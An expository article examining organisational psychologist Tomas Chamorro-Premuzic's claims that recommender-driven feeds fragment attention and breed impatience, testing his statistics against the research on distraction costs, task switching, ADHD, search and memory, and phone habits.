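# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic on AI, attention and the age of distraction

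## What does Chamorro-Premuzic say AI platforms do to their users?

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an Argentine-born organisational psychologist who argues that the AI behind social media feeds, shopping sites and streaming services is changing how people behave, mostly for the worse. He studies personality and leadership, particularly how employers can tell who will do a job well. Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), a firm that advises companies on their leadership, made him its first Chief Science Officer in November 2025. He is also a professor of business psychology at University College London and Columbia University. Earlier he was chief innovation officer at the staffing company ManpowerGroup and chief executive of Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells personality tests. Most of his interviews on AI identify him by his ManpowerGroup post.

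Chamorro-Premuzic (2023), in *I, Human*, asks whether people will use AI to improve the way they work and live or let it alienate them. Chapter 2, "Weapons of Mass Distraction", covers attention, and chapter 3, "The End of Patience", covers impulsiveness. Later chapters cover bias, narcissism, predictability and curiosity. In CTech's *There is probably an 80% consensus that free will is actually overrated*, he says he was under contract for a new book during the pandemic and noticed that he was dealing with AI a great deal and with other people very little. In McKinsey's *In the ‘age of AI,’ what does it mean to be smart?*, he explains that he wrote most of the text in 2020 and 2021. ChatGPT came out just as the book was about to launch, so "AI" in *I, Human* mostly means software that ranks and recommends rather than chatbots.

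IET's *Book review I, Human by Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* points out a nearly blank page before the table of contents, with one sentence on it: "This book examines the impact of artificial intelligence on human behaviour." The book hardly discusses machines taking over. His greatest concern, according to IEDP's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic reveals how AI is changing the way we live*, is that people have "managed to somehow automate" themselves and their lives. He also thinks people's faults came before the software. In a spring 2023 podcast for the World Economic Forum, he said that people were already quite narcissistic and that the platforms added "gasoline to the fire". He declined to make forecasts in the same interview because nobody has data on the future, and said he was describing the last ten years.

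Chamorro-Premuzic wants to avoid both exaggerating and dismissing the risks. He told McKinsey that people overreact to new technology and once feared that newspapers would end meeting in person, though he thinks those who worried about television had a point, since reading declined. Lynn Thoman's podcast episode with him is titled *How AI is Rewiring and Rotting our Brains*, but when she asked what all the time online does to the brain, he answered, "We don't know yet." He thinks those who predict ruined brains have little evidence, and he compares those who see no risk at all to the people who once called smoking safe.

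### Scarce attention

The argument starts with the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in the early 1970s that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when the amount of information grows but the day stays the same length. Simon was interested mainly in organisations and treated this scarcity as a problem to solve. Internet companies later made a business of capturing attention, selling advertisers access to it, and recording what it reveals. This market is usually called the attention economy.

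Chamorro-Premuzic repeats Simon's point almost unchanged. He told McKinsey that attention is finite, and that as more companies and devices compete for it, the little that people have left becomes more valuable. He says digital distraction costs the US economy $650 billion a year and multitasking lowers IQ by ten points. To Simon's point he adds that AI now does the sorting, so that people focus only on "what algorithms and artificial intelligence want us to focus on". Strictly speaking, this is what companies want, since they decide what their software should maximise.

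The software is a recommender system, which predicts what a user will respond to and uses the prediction to choose or rank what the user sees. For each post or video in a large pool, a typical feed estimates the probability that the user will click, watch to the end, comment or share. It combines these probabilities into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The system needs only records of what this user and similar users did before, not a theory of why people like things. Pedreschi (2025) uses the term broadly for AI-based algorithms that suggest items or content based on a user's preferences or requests, which includes assistants as well as feeds.

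MediaSmarts' *The AI industry* explains that social media companies design their feeds to maximise session length, return visits and engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares, because these measure the attention they can sell. Advertising makes up 98 percent of revenue at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, according to ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026).

### The loop

Chamorro-Premuzic gave Thoman his fullest account of how platforms affect their users. He said platforms encourage people to visit and stay so that the company can "datify" them, his word for turning preferences, choices and behaviour into digital records. Much of this data comes from deliberate self-display. People think hard about which Facebook groups to join and what to put on a LinkedIn profile, much as they think about what to wear to a party. Chamorro-Premuzic, a personality researcher, believes these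 choices reveal deep psychological traits, which he has spent his career measuring.

The platforms then train their AI to make predictions from these records, each of which shows how a person responded to a particular item. People spend most of the day "training AI to understand us better", as he put it to the World Economic Forum, by scrolling, liking and resharing articles they have not read. The platforms record a share whether or not the person read the article, so their data show what people do much better than what they value.

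Platforms then use these predictions to choose what to show next. His example is YouTube, where someone watches one video, sees the recommendations and keeps clicking. He notes that the suggestions are not always to the viewer's taste, and may be things "you will love to hate". Videos that anger viewers can also produce the response a recommender is designed to get.

People come back partly for novelty, which Chamorro-Premuzic thinks TikTok is especially good at providing, and partly because of other people. Someone posts about what the cat had for breakfast, gets 15 likes, and posts something equally trivial the next day. Hardly anyone replies that the post is boring, because that would be rude. He says this behaviour can make someone an influencer online, though a colleague who walked round the office announcing the same news and boasting about the business class lounge would soon annoy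 everyone. Users therefore supply much of the reward to one another, for free. Each return visit adds to the records, and the loop runs again with better predictions.

Like Chamorro-Premuzic, Pedreschi describes a feedback loop in which human users and learning algorithms evolve together, each continually influencing the other. Chamorro-Premuzic thinks that every turn of this loop makes the user narrower. In People Matters' *Should we worry about AI...or about humans?*, he says that the algorithms turn people into "a more exaggerated version of themselves" by suppressing whatever disagrees with them. But nothing in the loop as he describes it forces this result, since more data could also help a recommender find interests that a user did not know about. His claim that novelty keeps people on TikTok is also in some tension with his claim that AI pushes them into monotony. Both can be true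 if the videos are new but the behaviour is always the same, with users swiping to a fresh clip every few seconds. In that case, their habit of use has become predictable, but their taste may not have narrowed.

### Users as the product

Chamorro-Premuzic says platforms prefer monotonous users because they sell predictions. He told the World Economic Forum that platforms "have an incentive to actually constrain the range of behaviours" so that they can sell more accurate predictions to marketers and investors. He compares a friend so unpredictable that every birthday present takes thought and may still go wrong with one who is easy to deal with because they always sit in the same seat and order the same dish. AI, he says, pushes everybody towards being the second friend. Shoshana Zuboff had made a similar argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which he mentions in the book.

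"Selling predictions" is a loose description of the trade. An advertiser on a social platform normally buys the chance to show an advertisement, and the platform uses its predictions to decide who sees it. Suppose the advertiser pays $1 a click. If the platform shows the advertisement to people who click once in a hundred times, it earns $10 for every thousand views. If it can pick out people who click three times in a hundred, it earns $30. The platform therefore profits from accurate predictions even if it never sells them. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem* also links a more predictable consumer to a higher return on advertising.

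The claim that platforms make people predictable in order to profit goes further. A company can predict its users more accurately if it models them better or if their behaviour varies less. Chamorro-Premuzic has identified a motive for companies to reduce that variation, but this doesn't show whether any company acts on it. Some narrowing may simply follow from ranking things by past behaviour.

He also told People Matters that the AI business model rests on the value people attach to prediction, and that the market has overestimated how well the platforms know anyone. Spotify predicts his taste in music very well, and he finds everything Netflix recommends attractive, but each works only within its own domain. Someone would have to combine all the separate models to get close to a full picture of a person.

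Chamorro-Premuzic does not object to prediction itself. He earns his living from it, and The People Space's *Lost in the Machine* introduces him as a maker of tools that help organisations predict performance. He told the World Economic Forum that employers might analyse the metadata of staff emails to give people feedback on their work, provided employees understand what happens to the data, can opt in, and get some benefit from it. A feed whose users have little idea what the company records would fall short of the first condition.

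### Three films or a hundred

Chamorro-Premuzic told Thoman that AI can predict people's choices much better if it shows them two or three things and hides a hundred others, because "you have a baseline of 33%" and a little data will raise that to 50% or more. The baseline is the success rate of a random guess. If a viewer picks one of *n* equally likely films, a guess is right with probability 1/*n*, which is 1% for a hundred films and 33% for three. Cutting the menu from a hundred films to three therefore makes a guess 33 times as likely to be right, even with no data about the viewer.

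The same gain can be measured as information. Identifying one film out of a hundred takes about 6.6 yes-or-no questions (the base-2 logarithm of 100), and identifying one out of three takes about 1.6, so the short menu alone removes about three quarters of the uncertainty. These figures assume that the viewer picks something. If half of all viewers look at the three films and choose none, a blind guess is right only 17% of the time.

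A short menu can make a viewer's choices easier to predict without changing her taste. A woman might have a fixed order of preference over a hundred films, with an old western at the top. She picks the western when she is offered the full list. If she is offered only three recent thrillers, she picks the one she minds least, and the forecast of her choice looks far more accurate. When she gets the full list back, she picks the western again. To show a change of taste, a researcher would have to give people the full list after months of short menus and find that they chose differently from similar people who had the full list all along.

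The example also shows that raw accuracy can make a platform seem better at prediction than it is. A system that is right half the time among three films does only one and a half times as well as chance, while one that is right 10% of the time among a hundred does ten times as well and has much more information about its viewer. This arithmetic assumes a neutral menu, but real platforms fill theirs with films the software already predicts the viewer will like.

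Chamorro-Premuzic told Thoman that free will is "completely gone" for people too lazy to look beyond the top ten, first in films and then in books, restaurants and the rest. A limited menu doesn't support so strong a claim, and he is himself a counterexample. He told CTech that he ignores Netflix's recommendations and searches for two hours, by which time he has to go to sleep. His example of Google completing his emails supports his argument better. He says that if the suggestions were right 95% of the time, he would have to wonder whether he was still a creative agent. People writing emails aren't limited to three possible sentences, so that success rate would be evidence about the writer, or at least about how formulaic most email is.

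He puts only part of the blame on the software, because he thinks "the bias is in the human brain". He told Thoman that it would be very easy to adjust the algorithms to make people more open-minded. But if Spotify, Netflix, Amazon and even Tinder recommended things that people did not want but ought to consider, he predicts there would be "a mass exodus" to services that give people more of what they like.

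This concession weakens his argument, because if users would desert any platform that broadened their choices, demand is enough to explain narrow feeds without the incentive to produce predictable customers. He could reply that the platforms created the demand they now satisfy. In *AI is making people think faster, not smarter*, an excerpt from the book, mostly about impatience, Chamorro-Premuzic (2023) argues that people adapt to whatever their surroundings reward and then find the habit hard to change. But this reply is again a claim about changed tastes, and the menu example can't provide the evidence it needs.

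The predicted exodus of users is only a guess, and perhaps a poor one if platforms add just a little randomness. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a theoretical model in which very accurate recommendations make entertainment dull over time, while a little randomness raises long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes. The result still needs testing on real viewers. If it holds, a company that wants to keep its subscribers for years would itself benefit from surprising them now and then.

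### From prediction to production

Since ChatGPT's release, Chamorro-Premuzic has divided AI into two kinds. He told The People Space that "AI 1.0" covers the algorithms that help people choose faster, though not necessarily better, by curating their news, music, shopping, contacts and dates. "AI 2.0" is generative AI, which he calls less a prediction machine than "a production machine". A language model also builds text by predicting one fragment after another, but his labels describe what the user gets, which with AI 2.0 is a new piece of writing instead of a selection from things that already exist.

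The loop is a feature of AI 1.0. How far it applies to a chatbot depends on how the chatbot's owner makes money, since a company funded by subscriptions has less reason to prolong every session than one funded by advertising. Chamorro-Premuzic has a different complaint about AI 2.0, which is that people who let feeds choose for them can let chatbots think and write for them too. Both save time, and he asks how people use it. He told Thoman that workers who secretly use generative AI may save 30 or 40% of their time on a task but don't want to spend it learning something new.

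His interest in divided attention predates both labels. He told CTech about a digital marketing conference in about 2012 where technology firms presented the "second screen", the phone or tablet that people hold while they watch television. He found the idea bold at the time, and by 2023 he was counting three or four screens per person. Before the pandemic he had written about AI chiefly as a way to help choose leaders. After *I, Human*, his topics changed as the technology did. In a July 2025 column he asked whether AI would make thinking extinct, and in *At the top of the game*, Chamorro-Premuzic (2026) argues that generative AI will redefine jobs more than it eliminates them.

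## Do AI-driven feeds fragment attention?

Chamorro-Premuzic argues in chapter 2 of *I, Human* that AI-driven feeds fragment attention. Competition for scarce attention turns it into a commodity, and people try to keep up by doing several things at once, which in his view nobody can really do. He traces the problem back to the printing press, but he regards AI as the most centralised and standardised means of controlling attention so far.

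Chamorro-Premuzic has given two different theories of multitasking. He told McKinsey that multitaskers are "splitting the resources" they have between activities, but he told the World Economic Forum that "we never multitask" and only switch between tasks, losing some concentration each time. Under the first theory, someone who half-listens to a podcast while reading the news does both badly the whole time, whereas under the second she does one thing at a time and loses a little concentration at every switch.

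Psychologists measure the loss from switching tasks, called the switch cost, by timing people on one simple task repeated many times, then on two tasks that alternate. Someone might need 0.8 seconds to judge whether a number is odd when that is her only task, and one second when she has just judged whether a letter is a vowel. Her switch cost is then 0.2 seconds. Chamorro-Premuzic says research on this goes back to the 1960s or 1970s, so it can't by itself show that AI has made anything worse. For that he needs evidence that people now switch more, or lose more when they do, and that recommender systems are the reason, but he mostly offers a few striking figures.

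### The $650 billion

His figure of $650 billion a year for digital distraction in the United States probably comes from Basex, a research firm. Rediff's *Work place pauses?* (2006) reported that Basex surveyed 1,000 office workers and concluded that unimportant interruptions and the time needed to recover from them took up 2.1 hours a day, or 28% of the workday. At $21 an hour, Basex put the cost at $588 billion a year. By the end of 2007 it had raised this to $650 billion, the estimate that CBS News' *Information Overload Is Nothing New* discusses, and Needle (2008) reported that it had risen again to $900 billion. When the first estimate appeared, Facebook was still a site for students, Apple had not released the iPhone, and Basex was worried about email, instant messages and blogs.

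The $588 billion total implies roughly 53 million workers, since 2.1 hours a day at $21 an hour comes to $44, or about $11,000 over a 250-day year. The calculation is weak because it assumes that all of this time would otherwise have gone into work. CBS News asked whether the loss was new or just the same wasted time carried over to different technologies. An employee who reads blogs for ten minutes may once have spent that time at the coffee machine.

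By 2012 the same total was being attributed to social media. ProPakistani's *How Social Media Destroys Productivity?* (2012) republished an infographic from the website LearnStuff, which blamed instant messages, Facebook messages and tweets for $650 billion a year in lost American productivity. LearnStuff may have reached the figure independently, but the match is suspicious. CBS News' *Does social media really kill productivity?* doubted that GDP would rise by that much if nobody checked Facebook at work. The World Economic Forum's *The modern workplace is hopelessly distracting* (2019) credited the number to The Economist, at second hand, and gave it as $4,500 per worker. Dividing $650 billion by $4,500 gives 144 million people, which is about everyone who had a job in the United States in 2012. An estimate for 50-odd million office workers had apparently been applied to the whole workforce.

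The $650 billion figure often appears with another, 60%, which sources use to mean different things. In the World Economic Forum interview, Gayle Markovitz, citing the book, said that knowledge workers account for 60% of GDP and that their digital distraction costs $650 billion. Some accounts of the book now give 60% of GDP as the cost of distraction, which would come to more than $15 trillion a year. The Sector's *New research busts the myth of multitasking*, adapted from one of Chamorro-Premuzic's columns for the business magazine Fast Company, gives 60 to 70% as the share of workers who say they are distracted.

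The Economist's research arm, Economist Impact, has since produced its own estimate of $468 billion a year for the United States, according to Dropbox, which sells software for organising work. Fortune (2023) reported that executives and managers struggled most, particularly with unimportant meetings and notifications from email and the messaging service Slack, none of which are recommender systems.

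### Fifteen times the cost of sickness

Chamorro-Premuzic told the World Economic Forum that distraction costs about 15 times as much as sick leave and health problems. The ratio probably comes from *Ill health and distraction at work* (Bialowolski, McNeely and colleagues, 2020), which is based on a 2018 survey of 3,258 employees at one American manufacturer. Employees reported how many days of work they had missed through illness in the past 30 days and what share of the working day they felt distracted, and the researchers converted both into pay. For the average office employee, distraction came to $10,086 a year and sick days to $679, a ratio of almost 15.

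Employees could count anything as a distraction, including noise, chatty colleagues and feeling ill at their desks. Factory and office staff reported about the same share of distracted time. That would be odd if feeds were the main cause, since office staff presumably spend far more of the day at a screen. In both groups, the losses varied with how engaged people were in their work and how much acoustic privacy they had. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 615 workers at a Polish clothing factory, distraction cost 3,727 zlotys per worker and sick days cost 808, a ratio of only 4.6.

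So the figure of 15 describes one company, where 62% of the staff invited to take part did not answer. It can't be applied to the $650 billion figure, which came from different people more than ten years earlier. The study also compared distraction with sick days alone, while Chamorro-Premuzic adds "health related issues", some of which the study counted as distraction.

### The productivity slowdown

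Chamorro-Premuzic also uses distraction to explain a fall in productivity across the economy. He told the World Economic Forum that productivity rose in the first phase of the digital revolution, from 2000 until somewhere between 2008 and 2010, and "then it started going down". He suggested that people would not be very productive if they wasted half their working time on phones and computers. Nixon raised a similar possibility in *Is the economy suffering from the crisis of attention?*, a post on a blog run by Bank of England staff.

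American output per hour kept rising after 2008, but more slowly, and many economists date the slowdown to about 2005, before smartphones. The $650 billion estimate also fits Chamorro-Premuzic's timeline poorly, because Basex produced it in 2007, near the end of what he describes as the good years.

A constant amount of distraction wouldn't slow growth. If workers lose 28% of every day, output is lower by the same proportion each year, and its growth rate doesn't change. To take one percentage point off annual growth for ten years, distraction would have to get steadily worse until productive time had shrunk by about a tenth, for example from 72% of the day to 65%. This could have happened, but the available estimates don't show that it did. In 2006, Basex estimated that workers lost 2.1 hours a day, or about 525 hours a year. Some 17 years later, Economist Impact put the loss at 553 hours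 a year for non-managers. The comparison is rough because the two used different methods, but if feeds had caused the slowdown, we would expect a much larger gap.

### Ten IQ points

The article in The Sector and a February 2026 column both repeat Chamorro-Premuzic's claim that multitasking lowers a person's IQ by ten points, and compare the effect with that of cannabis. The claim comes from a test that the psychologist Glenn Wilson ran in 2005 for Hewlett-Packard's publicists, Porter Novelli. In *The "Infomania" Study*, Wilson (2010) explains that eight of the firm's employees took two versions of an IQ test, one in quiet and one while mobile phones rang and emails arrived. The average score fell from 143.38 to 132.75.

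The four men dropped 18.5 points and the four women 2.75, so the men accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the effect. Wilson never published the result in a journal. Reporters confused his eight subjects with a separate poll of around 1,000 people, and Discover reported that he had tested some 1,100 volunteers. When the journalist David Freedman asked about the research, Wilson's first response was "Oh, that damned thing," according to Cook's *Inside the multitasking and marijuana study*. The comparison with cannabis came from other people's studies. Wilson thinks it doubtful, because the phones almost certainly caused only "temporary distraction", whereas cannabis might conceivably do something more lasting.

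The test also has little to do with multitasking, because Wilson's subjects had only one task, the IQ test, and a lot of noise they had not chosen. Cook quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who won't change his mind until he sees a study in which people do worse with a mix of tasks they chose themselves.

### Twenty-three minutes

Chamorro-Premuzic told the World Economic Forum that someone who stops to answer a message needs 15 to 25 minutes to regain the same level of focus. He did not name a study, but the range fits a finding by Gloria Mark, who researches attention at the University of California, Irvine. Mark told Gallup that office workers resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They spent much of that time on other work, and Mark (2008) reports an average of 1.92 other strands of work before people returned to the first. The 23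 minutes is therefore the time until people resumed the task, and refocusing took a smaller, unknown part of it.

A 23-minute recovery is hardly possible in offices like these. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, watched 24 employees of one company for more than 700 hours, with a stopwatch and a notepad. On average, the employees stayed with one strand of work, such as a project or a client's problem, for 11 minutes and 4 seconds. A 23-minute recovery would take more than twice that long.

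The employees did say that interruptions caused problems. One said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again. They minded most when an interruption pulled them into a different project, and some found questions about their current work helpful. People who sat near their colleagues were interrupted more often but also worked longer before switching. This gives some support to Chamorro-Premuzic's hunch that offices may now be less distracting than homes, though he admits he has no data for it.

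Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) later measured the effect of interruptions directly in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to answer a personnel manager's emails. Each person did one batch undisturbed and two while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes. Excluding the interruptions themselves, people took 22.8 minutes when undisturbed and 20.3 to 20.6 when interrupted, with no more errors. When interrupted, they also wrote slightly shorter emails and rated their stress at a little over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 when undisturbed. The researchers suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Routine emails are an easy test, and a programmer halfway through a hard problem may well lose much more time. But these people could not have finished so quickly if every interruption had required a 15-minute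 reset.

Chamorro-Premuzic also says that switching can take up as much as 40% of productive time, a figure repeated in The Sector without a named study. If each switch takes *c* seconds and a person switches every *T* seconds, the share of time lost is *c*/*T*. For the office workers Mark observed, *T* is 664 seconds, so a 40% loss would mean losing about four and a half minutes per switch. If each switch took 0.2 seconds, as in the example of numbers and letters, a person would have to switch twice a second to lose that much.

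### Switching and the ability to concentrate

Mark's best-known later finding is that people now stay on one screen for about 47 seconds before switching, down from two and a half or three minutes in the early 2000s. Moah and Moore, in *AI Brain Fry Is Real, And It's Coming for Your Best Employees*, describe this as a fall in "average focused attention", but it measures how often people switch screens. The results depend heavily on what the researcher counts. In Mark's early studies, office workers moved from one event to another, such as from a phone call to a document, about every three minutes, but they changed to a different strand of work only every eleven minutes. Someone writing a budget report may switch between a spreadsheet and a document all afternoon without leaving the task.

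Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on one task, which researchers measure with tests. People may switch their attention far more often than they did in 2004 and still do just as well on these tests, because they can develop a habit of looking away without losing the ability to focus. The habit can still do harm, since most people work at desks with phones on them. But people who can still focus only need to remove the distraction, for example by putting the phone in a drawer.

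Chamorro-Premuzic suspects that the ability suffers too. In the February 2026 column he cites research in which people who often use several media at once did worse on tests of attention control and working memory. He says this suggests that frequent switching "may erode" the mental filters that make focus possible. Language Log's *Are "heavy media multitaskers" really heavy media multitaskers?* points out that the researchers carefully avoided claiming that switching has this effect. People who are easily distracted may simply use more media at once, or something else may cause both. The same objection applies to his remark that habitual multitaskers have less grey matter in regions linked to cognitive control.

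### What a feed adds

In these studies, the interruptions mostly came from other people or from workers choosing to break off. Chamorro-Premuzic's claim is about software that learns what will distract each user. To test it, researchers would have to let people keep their phones and apps and change only how an app orders its posts. Taking phones away would also remove messages, games and notifications, and any improvement could be due to their removal. Summarizing his case, IEDP attributes the "poverty of attention" to information overload, digital connectedness and easy access to entertainment, all of which would still exist if every feed showed its posts chronologically.

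Ranking might even reduce switching. Suppose one employee opens a video app once during the working day and stays for 40 minutes, while another opens it 40 times for a minute each. Both lose 40 minutes, but the first makes two switches, out of her work and back into it, and the second makes 80. By Mark's measure the first employee seems more focused, although she has watched perhaps a hundred unrelated clips. Feeds are designed to encourage both long sessions, which reduce switching, and frequent returns, which increase it. Chamorro-Premuzic means both when he says that platforms "hijack attention", but his evidence on switch costs bears mainly on frequent returns, since an employee loses very little beyond the 40 minutes in a long session.

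### Supervising AI agents

In his February 2026 column, published by Fast Company Middle East as *Why are some people better at multitasking?*, Chamorro-Premuzic extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user. He describes people who draft an email while an agent prepares their slides, or prompt three models at once while half-editing a memo. He says they become "supervisors of many shallow streams" and no longer write one coherent argument. Their attention moves from the problem to the tools meant to solve it.

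The commercial part of chapter 2 hardly applies here, since an agent that prepares slides doesn't have to keep anyone watching. How much the user switches depends on how many agents she starts and how often they need her input. An agent that works alone for three hours disturbs her less than one that asks for approval every two minutes. Chamorro-Premuzic gives no measurements of people supervising agents, but he says the result is often "an increase in work intensity". This fits Mark's email experiment, where people worked faster under interruption and felt worse.

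In the column, he is also less critical of multitasking than he was in 2023. He now calls the ability to juggle several tasks one of the most important that people have, though he still thinks most are bad at it. He describes an experiment in which a small minority, the "supertaskers", did simulated driving and mental arithmetic at the same time with almost no drop in performance. Moah and Moore put the share of supertaskers at 2.5%. If such people exist, the claim that "we never multitask" is too strong.

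Other people vary in how much they lose when they switch tasks. Those with more working memory, the amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once, lose less. Conscientious people also cope better than impulsive ones, and practice helps surgeons and air traffic controllers within their own fields. Chamorro-Premuzic says few people know how well they multitask. Heavy media multitaskers rated themselves as good at it but did worse on the tests, so an employer who wants to know how many agents someone can supervise would learn more from checking the person's work than from asking.

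## Do they make people impatient and compulsive?

Chapter 3 of *I, Human* moves from attention to patience. In the published excerpt, Chamorro-Premuzic argues that the AI age rewards people for reacting fast rather than accurately, so they rely on what behavioural economists call System 1, which is quick, automatic and mostly unconscious judgement. He doesn't object to intuition in experts, who develop it through thousands of hours of practice. But he says most people on Twitter give opinions on epidemics and world crises as quickly and confidently as experts, but without their knowledge. He thinks their impatience also keeps them from acquiring that knowledge.

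He thinks people adapt to these rewards and then find it hard to slow down. He noticed something similar in himself when he went home to Argentina after a year in London and childhood friends asked why he was in such a hurry. Fifteen years later, he felt the same mismatch when he returned to London from New York.

He also says that "patience is not always a virtue". Asking for a promotion usually works faster than waiting for one, and someone who waits for an email that never comes may miss better options. The right amount of patience depends on the surroundings and the problem. This makes his complaint harder to state, because if acting fast now brings better results, fast people have adapted well. He can still object that they become rigid. A woman swiping through video clips loses only a second or two on a bad one, so judging clips quickly works well. It harms her only if she also judges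 a mortgage or a news report that way. The chapter therefore needs evidence that people carry the habit over from the feed to other decisions.

### Rumours

Chamorro-Premuzic says that the top 10% of digital rumours account for up to 36% of retweets, because people reshare clickbait that matches their views. He misreports the figure, which comes from research on 125 rumours about American politics and some 289,000 tweets that spread them between 2009 and 2018. The researchers found that the best-connected 10% of "echo chambers", not of rumours, accounted for about 36% of the retweets. They defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had helped to spread at least two of the same rumours, and they linked groups that had members in common.

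Groups that share many members with other groups are bound to contain the keenest spreaders of rumours, so it isn't surprising that they produce more than their share. Their members tended to agree politically, but not overwhelmingly: about 62% leaned the same way as others in their group, compared with half of the pairs picked at random. Nobody measured how long users read before retweeting, which would be needed to support a claim about patience.

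### Television, games and ADHD

The excerpt also compares AI platforms with television and video games, which it says "show a tendency to fuel ADHD-like symptoms" such as impulsivity, inattention and restlessness. *Media use and ADHD-related behaviors in children and adolescents* (Nikkelen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2014) combined 45 studies and found a correlation of 0.12 between media use and these behaviours. Media use therefore statistically accounts for about 1.4% (0.12 squared) of the variation between children. "Fuel" implies that the media cause the symptoms, but CcaM, the research centre behind the analysis, pointed out that the results do not show which causes which.

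Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Screen time and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in children*, combined ten more recent studies with 232,125 participants. Heavy screen users had 1.56 times the odds of ADHD or high symptom scores. The odds ratio was 2.40 for children up to age six and only 1.16 for older ones. Results varied widely between studies. If recommender systems were the main cause, we would expect the link to be stronger among older children, who are much more likely to have social media accounts.

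Even the results for small children may not reflect an effect of screens. Murray, Casey and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms*, compared British children who watched more than three hours of television a day at age three with those who watched one to three hours. At age five, the heavy viewers scored about a third of a point higher on a ten-point scale of symptoms. But children who had watched no television scored a point higher, which television can hardly explain. Murray and colleagues found a matching difference in how considerate these children were, so unmeasured differences between families may explain the result.

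The closest test of Chamorro-Premuzic's claim followed 8,324 American children for four years from the age of nine or ten. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children’s attention* (2025), those who spent a lot of time on social media gradually became less attentive, as rated by their parents. Watching television and playing video games were not associated with this decline. Children who were already inattentive did not start using social media more, which suggests that the use came first. The effect was small for any one child. The researchers found no increase in hyperactive or impulsive behaviour, so the study supports chapter 2 better than chapter 3. Torkel Klingberg, one of the researchers, suspects that messages and notifications cause the inattention, and these would distract children even if no algorithm ranked their feeds.

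Other findings on impulsiveness conflict. *ADHD-Gaming Disorder Comorbidity in Children and Adolescents*, a review, describes a study of 3,034 young people in which the more impulsive ones played more video games, and playing then made them more impulsive. *Screen time, impulsivity, neuropsychological functions and their relationship to growth in adolescent attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder symptoms* reports that adolescents had more ADHD symptoms when they used more social media, but heavier use did not predict more symptoms later. *Fast-paced and violent media exposure are positively associated with ADHD and impulsivity in college students* reports that students who used more fast-paced media tended to be more impulsive, though impulsive students may simply prefer such media.

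### Search and memory

Chamorro-Premuzic says that instant Googling impairs long-term learning and people's ability to recall where their information came from. The best-known research on the subject, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google effects on memory* (2011), found that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of it, but remember better where to find it. This supports his claim about learning but not his claim about sources. Remembering where to find a fact is a little different from remembering where it came from, since someone may know which folder holds the fact and still forget who first told them.

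Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed success. In one of the four original experiments, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower when the words had to do with computers, such as "Google", as if the questions had made them think of the internet. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed replication of this result in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) followed the original design more closely and also found no effect. Its data, from 89 participants, were five times as likely if no effect existed as if one did.

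These failures don't affect the memory experiments. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, again found that people remembered less of what a computer saved than of what it deleted, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked. This looks more like a sensible division of labour than damage to memory. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. Individual results ranged from 0.85 standard deviations in the opposite direction to an implausible 4.38 in the expected one, so the average is not very informative.

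Saving something can weaken memory even without a search engine. In *The cost of saving*, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) showed students pictures of artworks and later asked them to tell each one apart from two similar images. The students recognised 76% of the works they had only looked at, 63% of those they had photographed and 54% of those they had captured in a screenshot. Guessing would have given 33%. Lurie and colleagues note that Socrates had a similar worry about writing. But saving things isn't the same as being impatient, and a patient student who photographs every slide in a lecture may forget them too.

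### Three hundred checks a day

Chamorro-Premuzic relies mainly on two figures as evidence of compulsive use. He told The People Space that 300 phone checks a day is average and that the average adult will spend 20 to 22 years of life on screens, but he did not name a survey for either figure. *Digital Addiction*, a 2021 paper by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cites reports from 2017 to 2020 that put Americans at 50 to 80 checks a day. Over 16 waking hours, that is one check every 12 to 19 minutes, compared with about one every three minutes at 300 a day. People may check more often now, but surveys can also differ in whether they count a glance at the time.

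The 20-year figure is easier to check. He told Thoman that people spend between four and six hours a day online. Six hours is a quarter of the day, which comes to 20 years of an 80-year life, but four hours comes to only about 13. So he applied the top of his own range to every day from birth. He also said screens take up "a quarter and sometimes a third" of a life. A third would be eight hours a day, or a little over five if he meant a third of waking time. His estimate of seven years on social media looks sounder, since it works out at about two hours a day, close to the worldwide average.

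Neither figure shows compulsion. A delivery driver whose phone displays a map for eight hours is a heavy user but has no habit to break. Someone who reads the news on her phone every morning has a habit, but she may be glad of it. Allcott and colleagues say that people are addicted when they have both a habit, meaning that using something today increases their desire to use it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, meaning that they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction.

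### Paying people to stop

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested for both with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To detect habit formation, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The paid group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, it should have disappeared when the payments did.

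To detect self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits on each app. A change took effect only the next day, and in most cases users could not immediately override a limit. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to restrict themselves this way. The feature was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day.

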